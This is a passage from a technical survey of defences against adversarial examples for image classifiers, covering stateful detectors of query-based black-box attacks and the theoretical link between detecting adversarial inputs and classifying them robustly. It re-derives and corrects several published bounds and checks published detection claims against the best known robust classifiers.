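Blacklight detected every attack in its first tests, usually within two to seven queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected the flagged ones. Li and colleagues also tested larger perturbations on CIFAR-10 with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the wrong class and gradually moves it towards the original. When perturbations could be as large as 0.2, four times the usual limit, Blacklight detected only 40% of these attacks. Lowering the required number of matches from 25 to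 15 raised the detection rate to 95%, but also raised the false-positive rate from practically zero to 0.74%.

### A model based on rounding

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) asked how far better extractors and thresholds could improve this trade-off. Their first model uses an extractor that rounds each of an image's $d$ values to the nearest whole number, so distances are measured in bin widths. The detector flags a query only if all $d$ rounded values match those of an earlier query.

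Each clean image $x$ comes from a normal distribution centred on its own point $p$, which has integer coordinates. The model counts a false positive whenever $x$ rounds to a point other than $p$, as though that point always held an earlier query. An image rounds to $p$ with probability $1-F$, where $F$ is the false-positive rate.

The attacker sends $x$ and then $x+\delta$, and escapes if the two round differently. One way to escape is for $x$ to round to $p$ and $x+\delta$ to round to something else. Noise is least likely to leave a bin when it starts at the centre, so the probability of a miss is at least

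$$(1-F)\,\Pr[\,p+\delta \text{ does not round to } p\,].$$

Starting from the centre, one coordinate stays in its bin with probability $2\Phi(1/(2\beta)) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. All $d$ coordinates stay with that probability raised to the power $d$. The detection rate $D$ therefore satisfies

$$D \le F + (1-F)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right) - 1\right]^d .$$

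The published theorem has a different expression:

$$D \le 1 - (1-F)\left[2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)\right]^d .$$

The bracket here is the probability that one coordinate leaves its bin, so its $d$-th power is the probability that every coordinate leaves, although the attacker needs only one to leave. The published inequality still holds because it understates the attacker's chances, but it is almost uninformative in high dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is consistent with a detection rate of practically 100% even when the noise is ten bins wide.

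The corrected version gives much lower ceilings. The false-positive rate here is 1%.

| Query noise, in bin widths | Ceiling for 3,072 values | Ceiling for 150,528 values | Published ceiling, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 8% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 1% | 100% |

In this model, a higher input dimension helps the attacker modestly, because each extra coordinate is another value that noise can push into a different bin. The ceiling falls to 50% at a noise scale of 0.136 bin widths for inputs with 3,072 values and 0.109 for inputs with 150,528, so multiplying the dimension by 49 lowers the noise the attacker needs by only a fifth.

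These figures do not apply directly to Blacklight, even though it also rounds, because the model requires all values to agree, which is much stricter than Blacklight's requirement that 26 of 50 hashes agree. On the other hand, the model places each image at the centre of its bins, while real pixel values often lie close to an edge.

### The general bound

The second theorem replaces rounding with any extractor $H$ that stretches distances by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$:

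$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\| \le \|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\| \le K_U\|x_1-x_2\| .$$

The ratio $K_U/K_L$ is the extractor's distortion. The detector reports a match when two queries have features at most $\tau$ apart.

For an attack query, the lower inequality means that a match is possible only if the noise itself is short:

$$D \le \Pr\!\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{\tau}{K_L}\right].$$

For two clean images, the upper inequality means that a match is certain if they are close enough:

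$$F \ge \Pr\!\left[\|x_1-x_2\| \le \frac{\tau}{K_U}\right].$$

A large threshold therefore costs false positives. Let $M_D$ be the mean distance between two clean images. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $M_D$ exceeds $t$ with probability at most $M_D/t$. Setting $t = \tau/K_U$ gives

$$1-F \le \frac{K_U M_D}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau \le \frac{K_U M_D}{1-F}.$$

Putting this largest possible threshold into the first inequality gives

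$$D \le \Pr\!\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\,\frac{M_D}{1-F}\right].$$

The length of the noise divided by $\beta$ follows a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, so the ceiling can be written with gamma functions. With $R$ for the distance on the right-hand side above, the bound becomes

$$D \le \frac{\gamma\bigl(d/2,\; R^2/(2\beta^2)\bigr)}{\Gamma(d/2)} .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function.

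In high dimension the noise has almost exactly the length $\beta\sqrt d$, with a standard deviation of only about $0.7\beta$. The ceiling therefore stays near 100% until $\beta$ approaches

$$\beta^* = \frac{K_U}{K_L}\,\frac{M_D}{\sqrt d\,(1-F)}$$

and then drops steeply. For a CIFAR-10 image, it falls from 99% to 1% as $\beta$ goes from 3% below this value to 3% above it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.4% on either side is enough.

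Dimension may also move the drop, depending on the clean images. If two images typically differ by the same amount in every pixel value, $M_D$ grows as $\sqrt d$ and cancels the $\sqrt d$ in the denominator. A higher dimension then makes the drop sharper but doesn't move it.

### How much noise would the attacker need?

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, and are independent between images. Two images then differ by about $0.35\sqrt d$. At a 1% false-positive rate, an extractor with no distortion has a $\beta^*$ of 0.36. A distortion of 3 raises $\beta^*$ to 1.07, which is more than the full range of a pixel.

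Hooda and colleagues mostly tested noise scales near 0.01, about 36 times smaller than 0.36. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists 0.1 for NES, which is still well below 0.36.

Measurements by Li and colleagues support a similar conclusion without assuming a pixel distribution. On ImageNet, the average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between random pairs of clean images. If consecutive queries differ only by independent noise, their distance is $\beta\sqrt{2d}$, so $M_D$ is at least 28 times the length of the noise. This figure is rough because consecutive queries also differ through the attacker's steps. Even so, the theorem clearly gives a ceiling of 100% for attacks like these.

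Much of the slack comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance. At a 1% false-positive rate, it allows a threshold corresponding to $1.01\,M_D$, but a threshold that large would match roughly half of all clean pairs if the extractor preserved distances. For the same reason, the ceiling barely depends on the false-positive rate in the range that operators care about. Lowering $F$ from 1% to one in a million changes $\beta^*$ by only 1%.

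A tighter version follows from the same two inequalities. Let $q_F$ be the distance that only a share $F$ of clean pairs fall below. The threshold $\tau$ can then be at most $K_U\,q_F$, and

$$D \le \Pr\!\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\,q_F\right].$$

This form shows why a few near-identical clean images can sharply lower the ceiling on detection. Suppose one clean pair in a thousand consists of neighbouring video frames 0.3 apart, while the attacker's noise has a length of 0.55, as it does for a CIFAR-10 image at $\beta = 0.01$. An extractor without distortion that matches the attack queries must also match the frames. The ceiling is therefore practically zero at any false-positive rate below 0.1%, even though clean images are about 20 apart on average.

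### Distortion in real extractors

The theorem requires $K_L$ to be above zero, so different images must always have different features. A continuous extractor with fewer outputs than inputs must give some different images the same features, so its $K_L$ is zero, its distortion is infinite and the ceiling is 100%. This applies to Chen and colleagues' encoder and to most encoders for measuring similarity.

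The hash-based detectors violate both inequalities. Two images whose values fall in the same bins have identical Blacklight fingerprints, so $K_L$ is zero. A tiny change that moves a value across a bin edge can change a hash, so no finite $K_U$ exists. PIHA ignores brightness and saturation, so images that differ only in these have the same features.

The proof needs the lower inequality only for an image and its noisy copy, and the upper one only for two clean images. If the lower inequality fails for a small share of noisy copies, the ceiling rises by at most that share. A useful measure of distortion would therefore compare how much an extractor stretches the distances between clean images with how much it stretches the attacker's noise.

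Even where the theorem holds, a larger distortion only raises the upper bound on detection, and actual detection may get worse. For example, suppose images consist of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the query noise has $\beta = 0.01$. An extractor that leaves the image unchanged has a distortion of 1 and allows practically every noisy copy to be detected at a 1% false-positive rate. If the extractor instead multiplies one value by 100,000, the distortion rises to 100,000, but the detection rate falls to 34% because the distance then depends almost entirely on that one value, which separates attack queries from clean ones poorly.

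### One comparison or a million

The $F$ in the general theorem is the probability that two particular clean images match. An operator needs the probability that a new clean image matches *anything* in the store. For a per-pair rate $f$ and $n$ independent comparisons, this is

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

With a false-positive rate of one in a million per pair and a million stored images, the false-positive rate per query is 63%. Keeping the per-query rate at 1% would require a per-pair rate of about one in a hundred million.

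In practice, the comparisons for a query are not independent, because they all involve the same new image. Suppose 0.1% of clean images are black, and that only these match one another. Both images in a random pair are then black with probability one in a million, which gives the same per-pair rate as before. But only black images trigger an alarm, so at most 0.1% of clean queries can cause a false positive. An operator therefore can't work out from the per-pair rate alone how many users the detector will inconvenience.

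Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a threshold at which, if all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images arrived in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them. This accounts for the growing store, but only for that kind of traffic and that number of stored images. A service that shares one store among all its users would need to recalibrate as the store grew. Blacklight's designers suggest emptying the store regularly, for example once a day, to limit storage and the number of chances for a false match.

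Related images are a greater problem than chance matches between unrelated ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* reports how often Blacklight, at its recommended settings, raised an alarm for sequences of 50 queries:

| Sequences, 100 of each kind | CIFAR-10 model | ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated clean images | 0 | 18 |
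| Harmless noisy copies of one image | 97 | 76 |
| Successive stills from a camera | 100 | 96 |

Blacklight had flagged camera stills that were near-copies, as it was designed to do. Retuning it removed all the false alarms, but detection fell to 53 of the 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

### What the noise experiments found

Hooda and colleagues measured the trade-off for Blacklight's and PIHA's extractors on a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 images and extrapolated because the comparisons took too long. To measure detection, they added Gaussian noise to 100 images at four values of $\beta$ and varied the threshold.

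Larger noise worsened the trade-off between detection and false positives. On TinyImages, PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight. On ImageNet, both deteriorated when $\beta$ rose above 0.01. Blacklight's deterioration roughly fits the estimate from its window length and occurs far below the noise scale at which the general theorem takes effect. The experiments therefore support the direction of the theorem's predictions, but the noise scale at which performance drops depends on how each extractor works.

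With only 100 perturbed images, a measured detection rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

The test of distortion is less convincing. Hooda and colleagues added noise with $\beta = 0.01$ to make 10,000 pairs of images, then divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between the images. On ImageNet, these ratios varied more for PIHA than for Blacklight, which they took as a sign of greater distortion. PIHA also had higher detection rates in that comparison, as they had predicted.

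But the noise vectors all had nearly the same length, so the spread of the ratios mainly reflects how inconsistently each extractor responds to noise. The upper constant in the proof concerns pairs of clean images, which the experiment did not include. Two extractors are also too few to show a relationship, because they differ in many other ways.

### More noise also hurts the attacker

An attacker could respond to all this by simply increasing $\beta$, but the noisy copies would then say less about the gradient at the original image. Hooda and colleagues try to prove this with a third theorem. It arranges $k$ noise vectors as the rows of a matrix $G$, writes $\nabla$ for the true gradient, and states that

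$$(1-\epsilon)\|\nabla\| \le \|G\nabla\| \le (1+\epsilon)\|\nabla\|$$

holds with probability at least

$$1 - 2\exp\!\left(-k-\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1.

The theorem is false as stated. For $k = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it implies that $G\nabla$ is almost certainly at most twice as long as $\nabla$. But each of the 1,000 entries of $G\nabla$ is a normal variable with standard deviation $\|\nabla\|$, so $G\nabla$ is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as long as $\nabla$, and the chance that it is at most twice as long is practically zero.

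Dividing $G\nabla$ by $\beta\sqrt k$ would give it about the right length, but $\beta$ then cancels out, so the repaired statement no longer supports the conclusion. An estimated gradient of the right length can still point in the wrong direction. If the loss were linear, the direction would be equally good at every noise scale. Larger noise makes the direction worse because the loss is curved, so its slope at distant queries differs from its slope at the input.

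The experimental evidence is better. Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients at different noise scales $\beta$, moved images along them and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. The loss rose less with larger $\beta$, so the noise that helped the attacker avoid detection also made each step less effective.

Li and colleagues found a similar cost in complete attacks. They added extra Gaussian noise to every query on CIFAR-10 and ran each attack 20 times per setting. These are the shares that succeeded:

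| Standard deviation of the added noise | NES, using scores | Boundary Attack | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blacklight detected every attack that succeeded. The Boundary Attack withstood the most noise, possibly because it doesn't estimate gradients. Unlike increasing $\beta$ within an attack, this test adds noise to all the queries, and the attacker does not use that noise to estimate anything.

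An attacker can also learn from the detector's rejections. The OARS attack does this by searching for the smallest noise and step size that the detector lets through. Its reported success against Blacklight varies widely. On CIFAR-10, one evaluation reports that OARS versions of HSJA and the Boundary Attack always succeeded, while *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* reports that neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. On ImageNet, the same paper reports that they succeeded in 35% and 55% of attempts, respectively.

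### Training the extractor for the task

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the high success rates in *AdvQDet*, for which they trained an extractor specifically to resist such attacks. They kept the weights of CLIP's image encoder fixed and learned 20 additional input vectors. During training, they made two altered versions of each ImageNet picture by cropping and similar changes, then attacked both with PGD. The training loss pulls the features of the two altered versions together, does the same for the two attacked versions, and pushes the features of different pictures apart.

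AdvQDet is designed so that an attacker's changes move the features little, while differences between clean images move them a lot. It reduces each image to 512 numbers, compares them with those of all stored queries by cosine similarity, and reports a match above 0.95 for small images or 0.90 for large ones. The service can then return its stored answer to the earlier query instead of rejecting the new one. The attacker learns nothing new, and a legitimate user who sends a similar picture will usually still get a correct answer.

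Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on five datasets. The averages were:

| Detector | Detected within 3 queries | Detected within 5 queries | Mean queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 49% | 50% | 27.1 |
| PIHA | 32% | 39% | 51.0 |
| AdvQDet | 97% | 99% | 2.7 |

The OARS versions of six attacks never succeeded against AdvQDet, but their success rates against Blacklight and PIHA ranged from 37% to 100%. AdvQDet also detected attacks within the first five queries when the attacker knew its encoder completely, although the similarity scores were somewhat lower.

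However, the tests do not include a false-positive rate for any detector, so the table doesn't show whether AdvQDet has a better trade-off or just a looser definition of a match. An encoder that assigns similar features to shifted, cropped and recoloured versions of a picture could also match more clean images that resemble each other. Comparing all three detectors on the same clean traffic, with the same number of stored queries and the same false-positive rate, would settle this.

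### Looking at more than one match

The ceilings so far apply to detectors that decide from a single match. A detector can do better by requiring several. Suppose harmless queries match something in the store 10% of the time and attack queries 70% of the time, and the defender can pick out 15 queries from the same source. If matches are independent, requiring at least eight gives a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. Noise that hides many individual queries may therefore fail to hide the attack. The independence assumption fails for video frames, because if one matches, the rest probably will too.

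*Query Provenance Analysis* describes a detector that uses the pattern of matches as well as their number. It builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. While estimating a gradient, an attacker sends many copies of one image, which form a cluster around a centre. The attacker's next step starts a new cluster nearby. Harmless matches tend to be scattered. The detector discards queries with weak links, then uses a neural network trained on graphs to examine the shape of the remaining graph. It had a false-positive rate of 0.04% and reduced the success rate of the OARS attack to 4.1%, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA.

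*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) uses the classifier's scores in addition to query similarity. Its first stage groups similar queries with a lenient threshold. Once a group has 15 queries, the second stage tracks the score of one class through the sequence and uses the Ljung–Box test to check whether successive values are correlated. Scores should drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each step using earlier answers, whereas scores for harmless near-copies should vary without a trend. In the test with 50-query sequences, this detector flagged all the attacks and none of the noisy copies or camera stills.

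The second stage can miss queries within a single round of gradient estimation, because they use independent noise around the same image and their scores need not be correlated until the attacker moves from that image. It can also flag a harmless video whose scores show a trend, for example when a car slowly approaches the camera.

The first stage compares randomly chosen windows from each image, and the paper gives a formula for how much the result can differ from a comparison of all windows. The formula depends on the chance of missing the best-matching pair of windows. With 45 of 203 windows chosen, roughly the CIFAR-10 setting, and one best pair, the formula gives a 78% chance of a miss, but this covers only one image. If the detector draws windows independently from both images, as the paper's definition states, the chance of missing the pair is 95%. Images with many matching windows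 are much easier to recognise, so the error matters most for queries that an attacker has altered heavily.

Park and colleagues avoid distances altogether. Their detector, GWAD, takes three successive queries, subtracts the first from the second and the second from the third, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two differences. For an attacker who adds independent noise $u_1, u_2, u_3$ to the same image, the differences are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$. In high dimension the three noise vectors have almost the same length and are nearly at right angles, so

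$$\cos\angle(u_2-u_1,\;u_3-u_2) \approx \frac{-\|u_2\|^2}{\sqrt2\,\|u_2\|\cdot\sqrt2\,\|u_2\|} = -\frac12 .$$

NES usually sends each noise vector with both signs, which gives a cosine of about $-0.71$ instead. Multiplying all the noise by the same factor leaves these angles unchanged, so a larger $\beta$ doesn't hide the pattern. A higher input dimension helps the defender because the cosines cluster more tightly around these values.

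Unrelated clean images also have an average cosine of about $-0.5$, for much the same reason, but their values are far more spread out. GWAD therefore collects the last 256 cosines in a histogram and uses a small neural network to recognise its shape. It detected 99.4–100% of the queries from six attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the attacker kept varying the noise scale, detection stayed above 99%, while the NES attack gradually became less effective.

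The angles depend on the order of the queries, so an attacker can disturb the pattern by mixing in other images. Park and colleagues added a first stage that compares rough outlines of the images and sets aside those that don't resemble recent queries. With this stage, GWAD detected 98.9% to 99.9% of attack queries hidden among harmless ones, but the combined detector again relies on similarity between images. A fixed camera pointed at a still scene could also cause false alarms. It sends the same image with new sensor noise each time, and if that noise is independent from frame to frame, the angles are the same as those of a gradient estimate.

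## Is it easier to detect an adversarial input than to classify it correctly?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detection is easier than robust classification only to a limited extent. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack up to $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be far too slow to run. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, while a robust classifier has to recover the correct label, and many researchers have treated it as the easier task.

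### Building a classifier from a detector

Treat the original classifier and its detector as one function $f$, which returns either a label or $\bot$, meaning that it rejects the input. The robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs $x$, with true label $y$, on which this system fails:

$$R_{\text{det}}^{\epsilon}(f) = \Pr\bigl[\, f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat x) \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x) \le \epsilon \,\bigr].$$

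Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, but rejecting an altered one does not. A detector that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 100%. For an ordinary classifier, which cannot reject, the robust risk is the share of inputs that a change within the budget can make it mislabel. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk.

Suppose $f$ has a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. The new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

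1. It runs $f$ on $\hat x$ and returns the label if $f$ accepts the input.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, it searches for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ accepts, and returns the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

To see why this works, take a clean input $x$ on which $f$ does not fail, and let the attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

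$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,$$

so $f$ labels $x'$ correctly too. The new classifier can fail only where $f$ fails, and its robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is therefore at most $\beta$. Its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as that of $f$.

Tramèr compares detecting and classifying adversarial inputs to detecting and correcting errors in an error-correcting code. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as the codeword 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, since it takes three to turn one codeword into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword. In Tramèr's reduction, clean images correspond to codewords and the attacker's change corresponds to the transmission error.

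### The converse, and what it costs

A robust classifier can be turned into a detector for attacks twice as large as those it withstands. Let $g$ be a classifier that is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$. The detector searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the received input for a point that $g$ labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and obtains a wrong label, the midpoint between $x$ and the attacked input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. If $g$ is robust around $x$, it labels the midpoint correctly. That label differs from the attacked input's, so the detector rejects the input.

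This detector also rejects every clean input that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of a different label. Its accuracy on clean inputs therefore equals the *robust* accuracy of $g$. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 would give a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the detector would reject or mislabel 21% of clean images, which few operators could accept.

Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists. The midpoint always exists for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances between real-valued images, but not always when distance is the number of altered values. In the three-bit code, a decoder that corrects one error also withstands every change up to 1.5, because the number of errors is always whole. The converse would then imply that a detector exists for three errors, which is impossible because three errors turn 000 into 111.

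### Checking published claims

The reduction makes it possible to compare a detector with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. Most papers on detectors do not report the robust risk, but a bound follows from figures that many of them do report. The system fails on an image if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or an attack on the image gets through. The share of images that fail is at most the sum of the three rates, so

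$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{clean error}.$$

The bound is pessimistic because the sum counts an image more than once if it fails in several ways. It also assumes the miss rate is for the worst possible attack on each image. If a paper tested weaker attacks, the formula gives the robustness its results would imply if no stronger attack existed.

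Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was more robust than any known at the time. The table shows a selection, including detectors by Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019) and by Jha and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
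| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 ($\ell_\infty$) | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 4.2 ($\ell_2$) | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($\ell_2$) | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 ($\ell_2$) | 75% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 66% | 79% |
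| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 ($\ell_2$) | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 7% | 5% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 30% | 55% |

The detector by Miller and colleagues had an implied robust accuracy of 75% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. If that were correct, a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. The tests most likely missed stronger attacks. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that did not target the detector, and later work broke many of these detectors.

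Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a detector for MNIST that missed at most 5% of attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 8.9. This claim is impossible at face value. The average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class is less than 8.9, so an attacker could usually submit a genuine image of a different digit.

Some of the gaps are only weak evidence of a faulty test. The implied figures for Yu, Grosse and Feinman and their colleagues exceed those of the best classifiers by just two to seven percentage points.

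The two exceptions were the log-odds test by Roth and colleagues and the detector by Jha and colleagues. The log-odds test was an exception only because of which figures were used. Against attackers who ignored the detector, its WideResNet results (99.1% detection, 0.2% false positives and 96.2% clean accuracy) would imply a robust accuracy of about 95%, far above the best classifier's 79%. The 66% figure presumably comes from tests against attackers who knew about the detector.

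### Falcon at small and large budgets

The same calculation applies to Falcon, the detector that adds noise shaped to each image. Shen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an informed PGD attacker. With a budget of 8/255, Falcon detected 66.49% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and the classifier's clean accuracy was 94.75%. The bound is

$$100\% - 5\% - 33.51\% - 5.25\% \approx 56\% .$$

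Falcon's result at 4/255 implies no breakthrough, because the corresponding classifier would need 56% robust accuracy, and the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had 79% at that budget in 2021. Classifiers have improved since. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255 by suppressing small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images. The same network's accuracy at 4/255 must be at least as high, because every attack within 4/255 is also within 8/255.

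A robust classifier without a detector can do better than Falcon at 8/255. It never rejects an input, so its robust accuracy with detection equals its robust accuracy, 75.28%. Assuming the attack changed nearly every label, Falcon's figure could be at most about 66%, even if all its errors fell on the same images. However, Falcon is meant for classifiers that the defender cannot replace.

The results at larger budgets are harder to believe. When Shen and colleagues raised the informed attacker's budget from 8/255 to 75/255, Falcon's AUC fell only from 0.914 to 0.875. By the AUC bound given earlier, an AUC of 0.875 means that at some threshold the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at least 50 percentage points. If the curve applies to the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a clean error of 5.25%, the implied robust accuracy is about 45% at 37.5/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's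 audit had 44% at 13/255, about a third of that distance. A budget nine times as large should help an attacker a great deal, so the attack at 75/255 was probably far from the worst case. The attack may also have been too weak at 8/255, but the plausibility check cannot show this at such a small budget.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to judge whether the original classifier's label was credible, using attacks aimed at both networks. The second network detected 38.83% of informed PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier's clean accuracy was 92.98%, so the bound is only about 27%. The attacks in the two studies may differ in strength, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean a worse detector.

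### Certified detectors

Some defences are evaluated by proving their robustness, which avoids uncertainty about the attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs for which a verification program proves that no change within the budget can cause an error. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under an actual attack within that budget, and it may be lower because the program can fail to find a proof for a robust input.

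A certified classifier can serve as a practical version of the detector in the converse. The defender uses the certification program to try to prove that no nearby point has a different label, instead of searching for such a point, and rejects the input if the proof fails. The detector therefore also rejects clean inputs that are robust but that the program cannot certify.

Tramèr compared the certified classifier of Zhang and colleagues (2020) with the certified detector of Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) on CIFAR-10:

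| Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy | Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The two defences match almost exactly when the detector's budget is twice the classifier's. This agreement is suggestive, but with only two pairs of figures it could be a coincidence. The theory is also less informative here, because unlimited computing power clearly helps with certification. In principle, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget.

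### Does an impractical classifier matter?

The search in the second step of the reduction makes the classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image with 8-bit values, up to $9^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{2931}$, lie within 4/255 of it. A good search method would not have to check them all, since any image that the detector accepts will do, but it is not guaranteed to find one.

A working detector therefore need not lead to a working classifier. Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would still be surprising, because lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but much lower accuracy on new images. The reduction requires no extra training data, so a detector trained on 50,000 images would imply a classifier trained on the same 50,000.

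Later work complicates this argument. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 71% to 74% by using more computation and 300 million synthetic images. Since generative models produced these images, more computation can partly make up for a lack of collected data. But Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

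In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes made the original label wrong. If 90% were a limit for every possible classifier at 8/255, the reduction implies that detectors at 16/255 would have the same limit.

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. The reduction does not rule out an efficient detector for this task, because such a detector would imply only an inefficient classifier. This artificial task may have little in common with recognising photographs, which people do robustly and quickly.

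Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved an equivalence between detection and mitigation that does preserve running time. In mitigation, the defender computes a new answer when an input arrives. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender flags an input whenever the new answer differs from the original classifier's. Since only one label is correct, a correct new answer will differ whenever the original classifier is wrong. However, a mitigating defender may also flag inputs instead of answering, so this result doesn't show that a defender who must label every input can do equally well.

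The argument fails for systems that generate text or images, because two different answers can both be correct. Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

### Where the option to reject helps

The reduction applies only when the measure of the attacker's changes obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches do not meet this condition, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size. The proof also assumes that the detector is a fixed function of one input, so it does not cover stateful detectors.

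Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that letting a classifier reject inputs can help in another setting. Their attacker can move an input's features any distance, but only within a small, randomly chosen set of directions. This attacker defeats every classifier that has to answer, however well behaved the clean data are. A classifier that may abstain can succeed if the classes are well separated and the feature space has many dimensions. Tramèr's classifier could not use such a detector without knowing which directions to search.

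Rejection may also help when the defender can adapt the classifier to the unlabelled test inputs. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines such adaptation with the detector from Tramèr's converse. In the paper's theory, if the classes are far enough apart for adaptation alone to withstand perturbations of size up to $\epsilon$, adding rejection raises the limit to $3\epsilon$. The method may fail to find a suitable classifier, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply. A practical version reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the paper cited. A year later, MeanSparse exceeded 73.9% without rejecting inputs or adapting to them.

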